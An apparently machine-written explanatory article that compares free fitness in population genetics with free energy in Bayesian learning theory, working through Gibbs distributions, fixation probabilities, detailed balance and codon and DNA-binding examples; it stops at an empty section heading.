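# Free fitness in population genetics and free energy in Bayesian learning theory

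## Fitness, loss, entropy and free energy

Population genetics is the study of how the genetic make-up of populations changes. In this field, free fitness is the sum of a measure of how much a trait helps its bearers reproduce and a term for how many genetic sequences produce that trait. In some models of evolution, the trait a population is most likely to show in the long run is the one with the highest free fitness. Bayesian learning theory studies how data shift probability among the possible settings of a statistical model. Its counterpart to free fitness is free energy, which balances how badly a region of settings fits the data against the region's size. The two formulas are nearly the same because each field's assumptions lead to a type of probability distribution that physicists first worked out for gases.

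A machine with 1,001 settings shows how the quality of settings trades off against their number. One setting makes a flawless product, with a loss of 0. Each of the other thousand makes a slightly worse product, with a loss of 0.1. If every setting is equally likely, the worse product is a thousand times as likely as the flawless one. Now suppose the probability of each setting is proportional to exp(−b · loss), where b measures how strong the pressure for quality is. At b = 10 the worse product is still about 368 times as likely as the flawless one. The two are equally likely at b ≈ 69, which is log 1000 divided by 0.1 (logarithms are natural throughout). At b = 100 the flawless product is 22 times as likely as the other. At every positive b the flawless setting is the most likely single setting, and the thousand others can be more likely only as a group.

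### Microstates, macrostates and the Gibbs distribution

Physicists call a complete description of a system a microstate, and a coarser description that many microstates share a macrostate. For a gas, the positions and velocities of all the particles make up the microstate, and temperature and pressure describe the macrostate. In the machine, the settings are the microstates and the quality of the product is the macrostate. Whoever describes the system chooses where to draw the line. De Vladar and Barton (2011) point out in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* that geneticists average over individual gene combinations to describe a population by the frequencies of its gene variants, and then average again over all the frequencies that give a trait the same mean and variance. The frequencies are therefore the macrostate in the first step and the microstate in the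 second.

The weighting used for the machine is a case of the Gibbs distribution, also called the Boltzmann distribution. It gives each microstate x the probability

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(−b · cost(x)) / Z.

The reference distribution p₀ holds the probabilities that would apply if cost made no difference. For the machine, it gives every setting a probability of 1/1001. The inverse temperature b is, in physics, one over the temperature up to a constant factor, so hotter systems have a smaller b. The normaliser Z is the sum of p₀(x) · exp(−b · cost(x)) over all microstates, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Z cancels from the ratio of any two probabilities, so only differences in cost matter. Doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling b.

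When p₀ is uniform, the distribution becomes uniform over all microstates as b goes to zero, and uniform over the microstates with the lowest cost as b goes to infinity. *Message-Passing Algorithms and Homology* (2020) notes the second limit for physical systems.

To find the probability of a macrostate A, add up the probabilities of its microstates. Suppose that A contains Ω microstates, all with the same cost c, and that p₀ is uniform over N microstates in total. Then

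P(A) = Ω · exp(−b · c) / (N · Z) = exp(−b · (c − S/b)) / (N · Z), where S = log Ω.

S is the entropy of the macrostate. The count multiplies the probability, so taking its logarithm turns it into a term that can be added to the cost inside the exponential. The combination c − S/b is the free energy of the macrostate, and the macrostate with the lowest free energy is the most probable. In the machine, the worse product has S = log 1000 ≈ 6.9 and a free energy of 0.1 − 6.9/b, while the flawless product has a free energy of 0. As b grows, the entropy term shrinks and the cost determines which product is more probable.

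If the microstates in A differ in cost, or p₀ is not uniform, the definition becomes

F(A) = −(1/b) · log Σ p₀(x) · exp(−b · cost(x)), with the sum over the microstates in A.

When the costs are equal, this gives c − S/b plus the constant (log N)/b, which is the same for every macrostate and so doesn't affect comparisons between them. The sum over all microstates is Z, so the free energy of the whole system is −(1/b) · log Z.

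### Why the Gibbs distribution is a minimum

The Gibbs distribution is also the solution to an optimisation problem, which is why it appears in fields unrelated to gases. Stating the problem requires a measure of how far one distribution is from another, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains this divergence in terms of surprise. An observer's surprise at an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave it. If outcomes come from a distribution q but the observer believes they come from r, then KL(q‖r) is the observer's average extra surprise compared with someone who knew q. It is never negative, it is zero only when q and r are the same, and swapping q and r generally changes it.

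Now take any distribution q over the microstates and compare it with the Gibbs distribution p. The definition of p gives

log p(x) = log p₀(x) − b · cost(x) − log Z.

KL(q‖p) is the average, under q, of log q(x) − log p(x). Putting in the line above,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p₀) + b · (average cost under q) + log Z.

Divide by b and rearrange:

(average cost under q) + KL(q‖p₀)/b = −(1/b) · log Z + KL(q‖p)/b.

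The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. So the Gibbs distribution p minimises average cost plus KL(q‖p₀)/b over all distributions q, and the minimum is the free energy −(1/b) · log Z.

We can check this on the machine at b = 50. A distribution that puts everything on the flawless setting has an average cost of 0 and a KL divergence from p₀ of log 1001, so its total is 6.91/50 ≈ 0.138. Spreading the probability evenly over the thousand worse settings gives a total of 0.100. The Gibbs distribution puts about 87% on the worse settings and 13% on the flawless one. Its average cost is 0.087 and its divergence term is 0.010, for a total of 0.097, which is lower than the other two.

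Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives essentially this one-line proof. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, trace the finite case to an exercise in a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback and the general case to Donsker and Varadhan in 1976, and add that Zellner rediscovered the result in statistics in 1988. Physicists know it as the Gibbs variational principle. Textbooks often state only an inequality, which drops the last term, KL(q‖p)/b. That term is exactly how far any other distribution falls short of the optimum, and *Information from coincidences* (2026) treats it as a "misspecification penalty". When the exact Gibbs distribution is too hard to compute, statisticians search a simpler family of distributions for the one with the lowest total. Because of this term, that distribution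 is also the member of the family with the smallest KL(q‖p).

If p₀ is uniform over N states, KL(q‖p₀) equals log N minus the entropy of q, which is the average surprise of an observer who knows q. For a uniform distribution over Ω microstates, this entropy is log Ω, as before. Minimising the total therefore means trading low average loss against high entropy, with 1/b as the weight on entropy. At the minimum, b is the entropy gained per unit of extra average loss.

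Alquier arrives at the same minimum without assuming that anything behaves like a gas. He wants a guarantee about the errors a predictor will make on new data, given the errors it made on n samples. For errors of bounded size, a theorem that Alquier credits to Olivier Catoni shows that, with high probability, any distribution q over predictors has an average error on new data of at most its average error on the samples, plus KL(q‖p₀)/b, plus terms that do not depend on q. The q with the best guarantee is therefore the Gibbs distribution. If there are M predictors and p₀ is uniform, settling on a single one adds (log M)/b to the bound. The log M is added because the best predictor has to be found, and it enters in the same place as the log 1001 of the machine.

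### The terms from evolution

A genotype is a heritable sequence, such as a stretch of DNA. A phenotype is a trait that the sequence produces, such as how tightly the DNA binds a certain protein. Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype, so genotypes correspond to microstates and phenotypes to macrostates. One of the two example landscapes in *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* (Kinney, 2026) describes a stretch of bacterial DNA with 75 positions and four possible letters at each, which allows about 10⁴⁵ sequences. The sequence entropy of a phenotype, S, is the logarithm of the number of genotypes that produce it.

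The fitness of a genotype is its expected reproductive success, and f is the logarithm of fitness. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* identifies cost with −f because the standard model of how mutations spread requires this choice. Without that model, any decreasing function of fitness could serve as the cost.

Chance also affects which genotypes spread. In a finite population, some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others, so gene frequencies change at random. This is genetic drift, and it is stronger in smaller populations. Geneticists measure it by the effective population size, N_e, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size* gives the example of a real population of 1,000 individuals that may drift like an ideal population of 100.

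Where drift is strong, luck often overrides a small advantage in fitness. Population size thus does the job that b did for the machine. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, made this exact for a family of evolutionary models, in which a selection strength ν, about 2N_e, replaces b. Since fitness is something to maximise and cost something to minimise, the sign flips, and the free energy c − S/b becomes the free fitness

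Φ = f + S/ν.

The reference distribution is the one that mutation alone would produce. If some mutations happen more often than others, this distribution is not uniform, and a weighted count of genotypes must replace the plain count. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* calls the resulting term mutational entropy.

Researchers disagree about how literally to treat N_e as an inverse temperature. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* accepts that ν is proportional to N_e, but argues that the constant of proportionality (1, 2 or 4, depending on how many copies of each chromosome an organism carries and how it reproduces) stays fixed only while the environment does. It therefore distinguishes population size from "evolutionary temperature". This objection matters little for predicting which of two phenotypes a population will show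 in one constant environment, because a single number then multiplies all the differences in log fitness. It matters more for comparisons between environments.

### The terms from learning

A statistical model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a neural network is a model with very many of them. The loss L(w) is the model's average error on the data when its parameters have the values w. The error on one sample is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. The prior is the weight of each parameter setting before the data are observed, and the posterior is its weight afterwards.

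Bayes's rule produces the posterior by multiplying the prior by the probability of the data under each setting and then dividing by whatever makes the total one. For n independent samples, the probability of the data is a product of n factors, and its logarithm is −n · L(w). So the posterior is proportional to

prior(w) · exp(−n · L(w)),

which is a Gibbs distribution. The prior is the reference distribution, the loss is the cost, and the number of samples is the inverse temperature. This takes nothing beyond Bayes's rule and the definition of the loss, whereas the corresponding result in evolution depends on a model of how mutations arise and spread. Levine also describes a tempered posterior, with exp(−β · n · L(w)) in place of exp(−n · L(w)). Setting β = 0 gives back the prior, β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a large β concentrates the weight on the parameters that fit best.

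The normaliser is the probability that the model assigns to the data, averaged over the prior. The Bayesian free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the normaliser, so a model that predicted the data better has a lower free energy. Suppose that a coin has an unknown chance w of heads, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and that two tosses both come up heads. A given w assigns this result the probability w², which averages to 1/3 over the prior, so the free energy is log 3 ≈ 1.10. A model that fixes w at 1/2 gives the two heads a probability of 1/4 and has a higher free energy of log 4 ≈ 1.39.

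Because parameters vary continuously, we measure volume instead of counting settings. A macrostate is a region of parameter space, and the prior weight of the well-fitting settings in that region replaces Ω. For large n, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's formula for F_n describes this weight through a number called the learning coefficient, λ.

### What "free energy" means here

Free fitness and free energy both come from the normaliser of a probability distribution, or from one macrostate's contribution to it. Definitions differ in whether they divide by the inverse temperature. De Vladar and Barton divide the entropy by 2N, as in the formula for Φ above, while Kinney defines free fitness as the logarithm of the normaliser, without dividing. F_n is also undivided, so it grows with the number of samples. At a fixed inverse temperature, the choice rescales the values of all macrostates by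 the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

The word "energy" can cause two confusions. In thermodynamics, free energy is the work that a system can do, and living cells depend on a supply of it. Free fitness has the same algebra, but a population does not store it or use it up. The other confusion is with the free energy principle in neuroscience, a theory that brains perceive and act so as to keep an upper bound on their surprise low. That bound, the variational free energy, scores an approximate belief against an observation. It is the left-hand side of the identity derived above, with b = 1 and the belief as q, and the Bayesian free energy is the minimum of such a left-hand side. F_n therefore shares its mathematics with the free energy principle but implies nothing about how brains work.

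## Free fitness in evolution by single fixed mutations

The formula Φ = f + S/ν assumes that mutations are so rare that at most one is spreading at any time. *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites* (2013) gives the condition for a stretch of DNA with ℓ positions, each of which mutates with probability μ per generation, in a population of effective size N_e. When ℓ · μ · N_e is far below 1, each new mutation either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next one arrives. For example, ten positions, a mutation rate of 10⁻⁹ and an N_e of one million give a product of 0.01, which meets this condition.

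A mutation fixes when every member of the population carries it. A substitution is the whole process from the mutation's appearance to its fixation. Between substitutions nearly all individuals share one genotype, so the population's history can be treated as a series of jumps from one fixed genotype to the next. The rate of each jump is the rate at which the mutation appears times the probability that it fixes.

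### The odds of fixing forwards and backwards

The fixation probability is easy to calculate in the Moran model, which has N individuals with one set of genes each. At every step, one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a random member of the population. Suppose i individuals are mutants, each with r times the fitness of a resident. The number of mutants rises by one if a mutant reproduces and a resident dies, with probability proportional to r · i · (N − i). It falls by one if a resident reproduces and a mutant dies, with probability proportional to i · (N − i). A rise is therefore r times as likely as a fall, whatever i is.

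To fix, the mutant has to go from 1 copy to N copies. If its number falls k times on the way, it must rise k + N − 1 times. Now consider the reverse event. The mutant has fixed, a single individual mutates back to the old genotype, and the old genotype takes over again. The number of mutants then goes from N − 1 to 0. Turning every rise on the original route into a fall, and every fall into a rise, gives a route for this reverse takeover, with k rises and k + N − 1 falls. The original route is r^(N−1) times as probable as its mirror image. Every route has such a mirror image, and therefore

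(probability that the mutant fixes) / (probability that the old genotype fixes again) = r^(N−1).

The probability that the mutant fixes is (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N). With N = 100, a mutant with a 1% advantage fixes with probability 1.57%, a neutral mutant with probability 1%, and the reverse mutant, which has a 1% disadvantage, with probability 0.59%. Even the favourable mutant usually dies out, but it is 2.7 times as likely to fix as the reverse mutant.

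Because r is the ratio of two fitnesses, its logarithm is the difference in log fitness between the new genotype g′ and the old genotype g. The ratio of fixation probabilities is therefore exp(ν · (f(g′) − f(g))), with ν = N − 1.

In the Wright–Fisher model, the other standard model of a finite population, all N individuals die in each generation and N offspring replace them. A common approximation, due to the geneticist Motoo Kimura, gives the fixation probability of a mutant with log-fitness advantage s as (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)). Dividing this by the same expression with −s in place of s gives exp(2(N − 1) · s), so ν = 2(N − 1). The extra factor of 2 arises because the number of offspring over a lifetime varies about twice as much in the Moran model, so a Moran population of N individuals drifts like a Wright–Fisher population of N/2. In terms of the effective population size N_e,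 ν is about 2N_e in both models. It is also about 2N_e for organisms with two copies of each gene, if f refers to an individual with two identical copies and each copy contributes half the effect, because the doubled number of competing copies offsets the halved effect of each.

### The stationary distribution

The other ingredient is mutation. Let p₀(g) be the probability of finding a population at genotype g in the long run if no genotype had any advantage. Mutation is reversible if, in that situation, changes from g to g′ are exactly as frequent as changes from g′ to g:

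p₀(g) · μ(g→g′) = p₀(g′) · μ(g′→g).

When selection acts as well, the candidate for the long-run distribution is

p(g) = p₀(g) · exp(ν · f(g)) / Z.

The distribution is stationary because the traffic between any two genotypes is equal in both directions, a condition called detailed balance. The traffic from g to g′ is p(g) times the mutation rate times the fixation probability. When this is divided by the traffic from g′ to g, the factors p₀ and μ cancel because mutation is reversible. What remains of p(g) and p(g′) is exp(ν · (f(g) − f(g′))), and the fixation probabilities contribute exp(ν · (f(g′) − f(g))), so the ratio is 1. As many populations therefore enter each genotype as leave it. No other distribution is stationary, because the number of genotypes is finite and a series of single mutations can connect any genotype to any other.

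Sella and Hirsh derived the steady state of fixed genotypes in this form, and *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* credits Berg and coworkers with the same analogy. *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites* shows that the exponential holds beyond the Moran and Wright–Fisher models, for any reversible population model in which fixation depends only on fitness ratios. For three genotypes a, b and c, detailed balance requires the odds of b over a times the odds of c over b to equal the odds of c over a. If the odds are a function f of the fitness ratio r, then f(xy) = f(x)f(y) for any two ratios x and y, and the only smooth functions with this property are powers, r^ν. All such population models therefore give the same form of distribution and can differ only in the value of ν.

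They can also differ in speed. de Vladar and Barton compare evolution with the Metropolis algorithm, a computer method for drawing samples. The algorithm proposes a random change, accepts it if a chosen score rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. A population, by contrast, loses most of its favourable mutations. But if the score is fitness to the power ν, the ratio of forward to backward move probabilities is the same in both processes, so both end up with the same distribution.

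In 1931, the geneticist Sewall Wright gave a related formula for the probability distribution of x, the frequency of one of two variants of a gene. The probability density is proportional to (mean fitness)^(2N) times a mutation factor, [x(1 − x)]^(4Nμ−1). If 4Nμ is small, the mutation factor puts nearly all the probability close to x = 0 and x = 1, where the whole population has the same variant. The ratio of the probabilities near these two points is then the ratio of the mean fitnesses there, raised to the power 2N, as in the formula for fixed genotypes.

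### Phenotypes and the crossover

If all of a phenotype's genotypes have log fitness f and mutation favours none of them, the phenotype's total probability is proportional to exp(νΦ), as for any macrostate.

Compare a rare phenotype A with a common phenotype B, where A is the fitter. The two are equally probable when their free fitnesses are equal, which happens at

ν* = ΔS / Δf = (S_B − S_A) / (f_A − f_B).

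The phenotype with more genotypes is more probable below ν*, and the fitter phenotype is more probable above it. Suppose phenotype A has 100 genotypes, phenotype B has 10,000, and A's log fitness is higher by 0.001. Then ΔS = log 100 ≈ 4.6 and ν* ≈ 4,600, which corresponds to an effective population size of about 2,300. With N_e = 1,000, a population is 13.5 times as likely to show B as A, although each A genotype is 7.4 times as probable as each B genotype. With N_e = 5,000, A is 220 times as likely as B. If the fitter phenotype also had more genotypes, it would be more probable at every population size.

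Real differences in S can be much larger than in this example. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) reviews models that assign phenotypes to sequences, and reports that the number of genotypes per phenotype often varies over many orders of magnitude. If one phenotype has ten billion times as many genotypes as another, ΔS ≈ 23, and an advantage of 0.001 would outweigh this difference only if ν were above 23,000.

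A macrostate can also be broader than one phenotype. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* studies what happens after a gene for a regulatory protein duplicates. It sorts all genotypes into a few outcomes, such as "one copy regulates both target genes and the other copy no longer binds anything", and computes the steady state with exp(2NF) as the selection factor, where F is fitness.

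### Two codons

The simplest example has two genotypes that differ only in which codon they use for one amino acid. A codon is a group of three DNA letters that specifies an amino acid in a protein, and several codons can specify the same one. Switching between them leaves the protein unchanged but can slightly affect fitness, for instance if cells translate one codon faster. If the preferred codon has a log-fitness advantage of s and mutation is equally likely in both directions, the odds of the preferred codon are exp(νs). At νs = 1 the odds are e to 1, so the population has the preferred codon 73% of the time.

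With s = 0.0001, νs = 1 corresponds to N_e = 5,000. A population of 500 would have the preferred codon 52.5% of the time, and a population of 50,000 would have it 99.995% of the time. Nobody can watch one site long enough to check these percentages, but a genome contains many sites with the same choice of codons. At N_e = 5,000, about 73% of them should have the preferred codon at any one moment.

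If mutations towards the other codon are twice as frequent as mutations towards the preferred one, mutation alone would give the preferred codon a third of the time. At νs = 1, the odds in favour of the preferred codon are then e to 2, so its share falls to 58%. Below νs = log 2 ≈ 0.69, the other codon is more common.

Sella and Hirsh found that harmful and beneficial substitutions occur at the same rate at steady state, because detailed balance requires equal rates in both directions. The example shows this with equal mutation rates. At νs = 1, a mutation to the worse codon fixes 0.58 times as often as a neutral mutation, and a mutation to the better codon fixes 1.58 times as often. But the population has the better codon 73% of the time, so harmful mutations arise more often. Harmful substitutions therefore occur at 0.73 × 0.58 ≈ 0.43 of the neutral rate, and beneficial ones at 0.27 × 1.58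 ≈ 0.43.

Sella and Hirsh point out that this contradicts a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution, which attributes much of the change in DNA to slightly harmful mutations that drift to fixation. At steady state, harmful substitutions keep occurring, but an equal number of beneficial ones reverse their effect. A beneficial substitution may therefore restore fitness that the population lost to drift earlier, and need not be a response to a new environment.

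### Why free fitness never decreases

Long before Sella and Hirsh's paper, Iwasa (1988), in *Free fitness that always increases in evolution*, had defined free fitness for a whole probability distribution. Imagine many separate populations evolving under identical conditions, and let q(g) be the fraction that have genotype g at a given time. In the notation used here, the free fitness of q is

Φ[q] = (average of f under q) − KL(q‖p₀)/ν.

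The identity for the Gibbs distribution, with the sign reversed because fitness is something to maximise, gives

Φ[q] = (log Z)/ν − KL(q‖p)/ν.

Here p is the stationary distribution and Z its normaliser. Only the last term changes with time, so free fitness never decreases if the distance KL(q‖p) never increases.

Free fitness never decreases because of a general property of Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Call the ratio q(g)/p(g) the excess of genotype g. After one step, the excess of each genotype is a weighted average of the previous excesses of the genotypes it can be reached from in that step. The weight of each source genotype is its share of the arrivals under the stationary distribution p, so the weights are positive and add up to one. KL(q‖p) is the average over p of excess × log(excess), which is a convex function of the excess. Averaging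 the inputs of a convex function cannot raise its average, so KL(q‖p) never increases. Free fitness reaches its maximum when every excess equals 1, so that q = p.

In the codon example at νs = 1, suppose that every population starts with the preferred codon. As some populations lose it, average log fitness, measured from the worse codon, falls from s to 0.73s at equilibrium. Free fitness rises from 0.31s to 0.62s, because the gain in entropy more than makes up for the loss in fitness. Unlike free fitness, average log fitness can fall as populations approach equilibrium.

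Iwasa's result applies to any Markov process whose steady state gives every state a positive probability. His examples include the development of an ecological community and three models of evolution. To make the result this general, he has to define a suitable "index" for each state, which takes the place of log fitness in the formula. In many cases the index has a clear biological meaning, such as the logarithm of the population's mean fitness, but it need not have one. According to de Vladar and Barton, physicists later rediscovered the principle twice, in more restricted forms.

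### Three quantities with the same name

Researchers use "free fitness" for three related quantities. Iwasa's is defined for a distribution, and it is the only one that changes as populations evolve. The score Φ = f + S/ν is defined for a phenotype and stays constant as long as the environment and the population size do. A single population regularly moves from a phenotype with a higher score to one with a lower score. The theorem that free fitness never decreases applies only to the distribution over many populations, or over many possible histories of one population.

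Kinney's version, the undivided logarithm of the normaliser, is a property of the whole landscape. It is useful because its first and second derivatives with respect to ν are the mean and variance of log fitness at that ν.

The three quantities differ mainly in how many genotypes they cover. The maximum of Iwasa's free fitness is (log Z)/ν. If only the genotypes of one phenotype are allowed, the maximum is that phenotype's score, up to a constant shared by all phenotypes. In the codon example at νs = 1, each codon is a phenotype with a single genotype, so the scores are s and 0. Iwasa's free fitness peaks at 0.62s, while Kinney's is log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31, or 1.31s after dividing by ν. The remaining difference of 0.69s is (log 2)/ν, because Kinney sums over the two genotypes instead of averaging.

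### When mutations are frequent

The stationary distribution fails most clearly when mutations arrive faster than they fix. RNA viruses mutate at around 10⁻⁵ per position, so with ten positions and an N_e of one million, ℓ · μ · N_e is 100. Many genotypes coexist in such a population. *Thermodynamics of Neutral Protein Evolution* notes that when N · μ ≫ 1, the population never converges to a single sequence. Theorists call it a quasispecies, which *Quasi-Equilibrium States and Phase Transitions in Biological Evolution* defines as a population of closely related sequences dominated by one or several master copies.

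Success then depends on a genotype's mutants as well as on its own fitness. Suppose that genotype A leaves 1.2 times as many offspring as genotype B, but that all of A's mutations are fatal, whereas only 20% of B's are and the rest lead to genotypes just like B. If each offspring mutates with probability U, A's line grows in proportion to 1.2 · (1 − U) and B's in proportion to 1 − 0.2U, so B wins if U is above 0.2. At U = 0.5, the figures are 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because B sits on a lower but flatter part of the fitness landscape. It does not depend on drift, so it happens even in an infinite population, where the formula for rare mutations would always favour A.

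Both effects favour phenotypes that many sequences produce, but for different reasons. When mutations are rare and reversible, only the number of genotypes matters, and the connections between them don't affect the stationary distribution. When mutations are frequent, the connections matter because they determine how many offspring stay fit. *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary forces, and robustness* (Rao and Leibler, 2022) illustrates this with a 12 × 12 grid of types that mutate only into their neighbours. The grid has islands of fast-reproducing types, all equally fast, among slowly reproducing ones. In the simulations, a type in a compact square island was about ten thousand times as likely as one in a narrow strip, and a fast type with only slow neighbours had a probability below 10⁻¹⁰. With rare, symmetric mutations, all these fast types would be equally likely. Rao and Leibler stress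 that the population becomes robust to mutation although nothing in the model selects for robustness as such.

At least one model has an exact solution that does not require mutations to be rare. In *Evolution with recombination as Gibbs sampling*, Poulton, Altenberg and Watkins (2023) derive a stationary distribution over whole populations that is the product of two factors. One depends on the mutation rate and population size and the other only on fitness, and the same product arises in Bayesian statistics as prior times likelihood. The result relies on an unusual form of reproduction in which each new individual draws every one of its genes independently from the entire population, which they regard as a natural abstraction of sex. Earlier models with many genes, ordinary recombination and arbitrary selection do not satisfy detailed balance, so this method does not carry over to them.

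### One-way mutation

The formula can fail even when mutations are rare if mutation is irreversible. Suppose mutation turns genotype a into b, b into c and c into a, but never the reverse. Without selection, each genotype would be present a third of the time. If a has an advantage of νs = 1 over the other two, the formula predicts 58% for a and 21% each for b and c, but the actual steady state is 51% for a, 30% for b and 19% for c. Although b and c are equally fit and equally common under mutation alone, b is more than 1.5 times as frequent as c, because a keeps turning into b, while c is soon replaced by the fitter a.

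This cycle still has a unique steady state, and Iwasa's theorem still applies to it. But his index no longer equals log fitness plus a constant, so counting genotypes and measuring their fitness is not enough to predict the outcome. de Vladar and Barton list several situations that generally violate detailed balance, including genes with more than two variants, recombination or migration about as strong as selection, and selection that depends on how common a variant is. They also cite evidence from evolutionary trees that the proportion of the letters G and C in some genomes has shifted over time. The size of the formula's error depends on the case, and in the three-genotype example the formula still predicts the right winner.

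### Changing environments

A lasting change in the environment changes f, and the population starts moving towards a new stationary distribution. If the environment keeps changing, the population may never reach one. Mustonen and Lässig (2010), in *Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution*, remark that equilibrium may be the exception in systems under natural selection. They replace fitness with fitness flux, the selective advantage of a variant times the rate at which its frequency changes. Adding up the flux over a population's history gives its total adaptation. In an experiment on bacteria that adapted to an antibiotic through five changes in one protein, the total is the sum of the five measured selection coefficients, taken in the order in which the changes happened.

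When the fitness of each genotype is constant over time, the cumulative flux equals the fitness gained. When it varies, the two can differ, and comparing the fitness of populations at different times has no clear meaning. The last population may be less fit than the first in the old environment but fitter in the new one.

Mustonen and Lässig prove an inequality that holds for arbitrary changes in selection. In the notation used here, ν times the average cumulative flux is at least as large as the increase in KL(q‖p₀), the distance from the neutral distribution. In the codon example, suppose the population starts with each codon half the time and selection suddenly gives one codon an advantage of νs = 1. That codon's share climbs from 50% to 73%, so ν times the flux is 0.23, while the distance from the neutral distribution grows by only 0.11. If selection instead grows very slowly from zero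 to the same strength, ν times the flux is also 0.11, and the two sides are equal. de Vladar and Barton borrow the thermodynamic term "reversible" for such slow changes. The extra 0.12 in the sudden case is comparable to the work wasted when a gas expands abruptly.

If the preference keeps switching between the codons, each switch brings new flux, and beneficial substitutions outnumber harmful ones for as long as the switching lasts. This is what Mustonen and Lässig mean when they call adaptation a generic state of populations. Their result also allows negative flux, notably when a population shrinks. If ν falls by half in the codon example, the share of the preferred codon falls from 73% to 62%. The inequality requires a neutral equilibrium as its baseline. Without one, a similar relation holds for fitness flux and mutation flux combined.

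### Forces without a landscape

Both the formula and Wright's picture of a landscape assume that each state has a fixed log fitness, its height on the landscape, so gains and losses cancel along any route that returns to its starting point. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors competition, which biologists have observed in bacteria and lizards. Each of three types beats one of the others and loses to the third, so a population can go round the cycle and gain an advantage at every step, which no assignment of log fitness to the three types can reproduce.

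Rao and Leibler find that even a constant environment with a fixed reproduction rate for each type is not enough to restore the landscape. Their states are whole populations, described by the number of individuals of each type. For any two states, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the forward and backward transition probabilities and split it into two parts. The first part is a difference in height between the two states. The second part generally does not sum to zero around a closed loop, so it cannot be written as a difference in height. It comes from the combination of mutation and drift, and typically favours uniform populations over mixed ones. It becomes a difference in height when the probability of a mutation depends only on the type it produces, not on the type it starts from. The steady state is then again an exponential of a height function.

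These loops run through mixed populations. The formula for rare mutations includes only jumps between uniform populations, so it can give the right steady state for fixed genotypes even in a model whose full dynamics have no landscape.

### How long equilibrium takes

Even when the formula gives the steady state exactly, populations may not have had time to reach it. *Synonymous codon usage and selection on proteins* calculates that the frequencies of two codons take on the order of 1/μ generations to settle, both in very large populations and in nearly uniform ones. In the codon example at νs = 1, the gap to the steady state shrinks by a factor of e every 0.46/μ generations. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, roughly that of humans, this is 46 million generations, or more than a billion years.

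Bacteria reproduce faster, so they go through more generations in the same time. Suppose a lineage has had 10¹² generations at a mutation rate of 10⁻¹⁰. This is a hundred times 1/μ, long enough for individual positions to reach equilibrium. The 75 positions of Kinney's bacterial sequence would go through about 7,500 neutral substitutions, so the lineage could visit only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁴⁵ possible sequences. But if each position contributes separately to log fitness, each reaches equilibrium by itself, and the probability of a phenotype does too. In the same way, a gas reaches its equilibrium pressure without passing through every arrangement of its molecules. *Generalization of the Ewens sampling formula to arbitrary fitness landscapes* describes a comparable steady state, where statistics such as the number of distinct gene variants stay constant while new genotypes keep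 appearing in the population.

The argument is weaker when positions interact, because a population may then have to pass through unfit genotypes to get from one fit phenotype to another. As Manrubia and colleagues recount, Salisbury calculated that possible proteins vastly outnumber all the proteins that have ever existed, and concluded that mutation had almost no chance of finding one that works. Maynard Smith suggested in reply that working proteins form connected networks, so evolution can move through them one mutation at a time. Later experiments confirmed that such networks exist. In some simplified models of protein folding, however, the networks are small and mostly disconnected.

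If two phenotypes have no such connection, the population has to cross a valley, and de Vladar and Barton note that the rate of crossing is proportional to the probability of being at the lowest point the population must pass through. Suppose the only route runs through a single genotype whose log fitness is lower by 20/ν. A mutation into that genotype fixes about 4 × 10⁻⁸ times as often as a neutral one, so the wait is about 24 million times as long. Doubling the population size raises the 20 to 40 and multiplies the wait by about another 240 million, even though it also strengthens the stationary distribution's bias toward the fitter phenotype. Mutation also produces common phenotypes sooner and more often than rare ones, so a population can settle on a common phenotype long before a fitter, rarer one appears.

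## DNA binding sites: fitness against the number of sequences

A cell switches many of its genes on and off with transcription factors, proteins that bind to short stretches of DNA near a gene and make the gene easier or harder to read. Because these binding sites are short and their phenotype is a single number, how tightly the protein binds, we can count exactly how many sequences produce each phenotype.

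### How a protein recognises its site

A transcription factor is positively charged and the backbone of DNA is negatively charged, so the protein sticks weakly to any sequence. At the right sequence, it changes shape and also forms hydrogen bonds with individual letters. Lässig (2007) reviews measurements on several bacterial proteins in *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics*. Each position contributes to the bond almost independently of the others, one letter usually fits best, and a wrong letter weakens the bond by 1 to 3 k_BT, where k_BT is roughly the energy of one molecule's thermal motion. Khatri and Goldstein (2015) explain in *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* that a wrong letter weakens the bond so much because it also keeps the DNA from bonding with the surrounding water.

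For rough estimates, Lässig assumes that each mismatch weakens binding by 2 k_BT, which divides the odds that the protein occupies the site by e² ≈ 7.4. The rest of the genome also competes for the protein, but Lässig estimates that in bacteria this competition is just weak enough for a single copy to occupy a perfect site about half the time. In a cell with 100 copies, the protein then occupies a perfect site 99% of the time, a site with one mismatch 93%, with two 65%, with three 20% and with four 3%. A site can therefore still work with a couple of mismatches, but not many more.

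The competition also sets a minimum length for binding sites. A bacterial genome has on the order of a million letters, and there are about a million (4¹⁰) possible sequences of ten letters, so any given one appears by chance about once. A much shorter site would have many exact copies elsewhere in the genome. Real bacterial sites have 10 to 15 letters.

### Ten positions, counted in full

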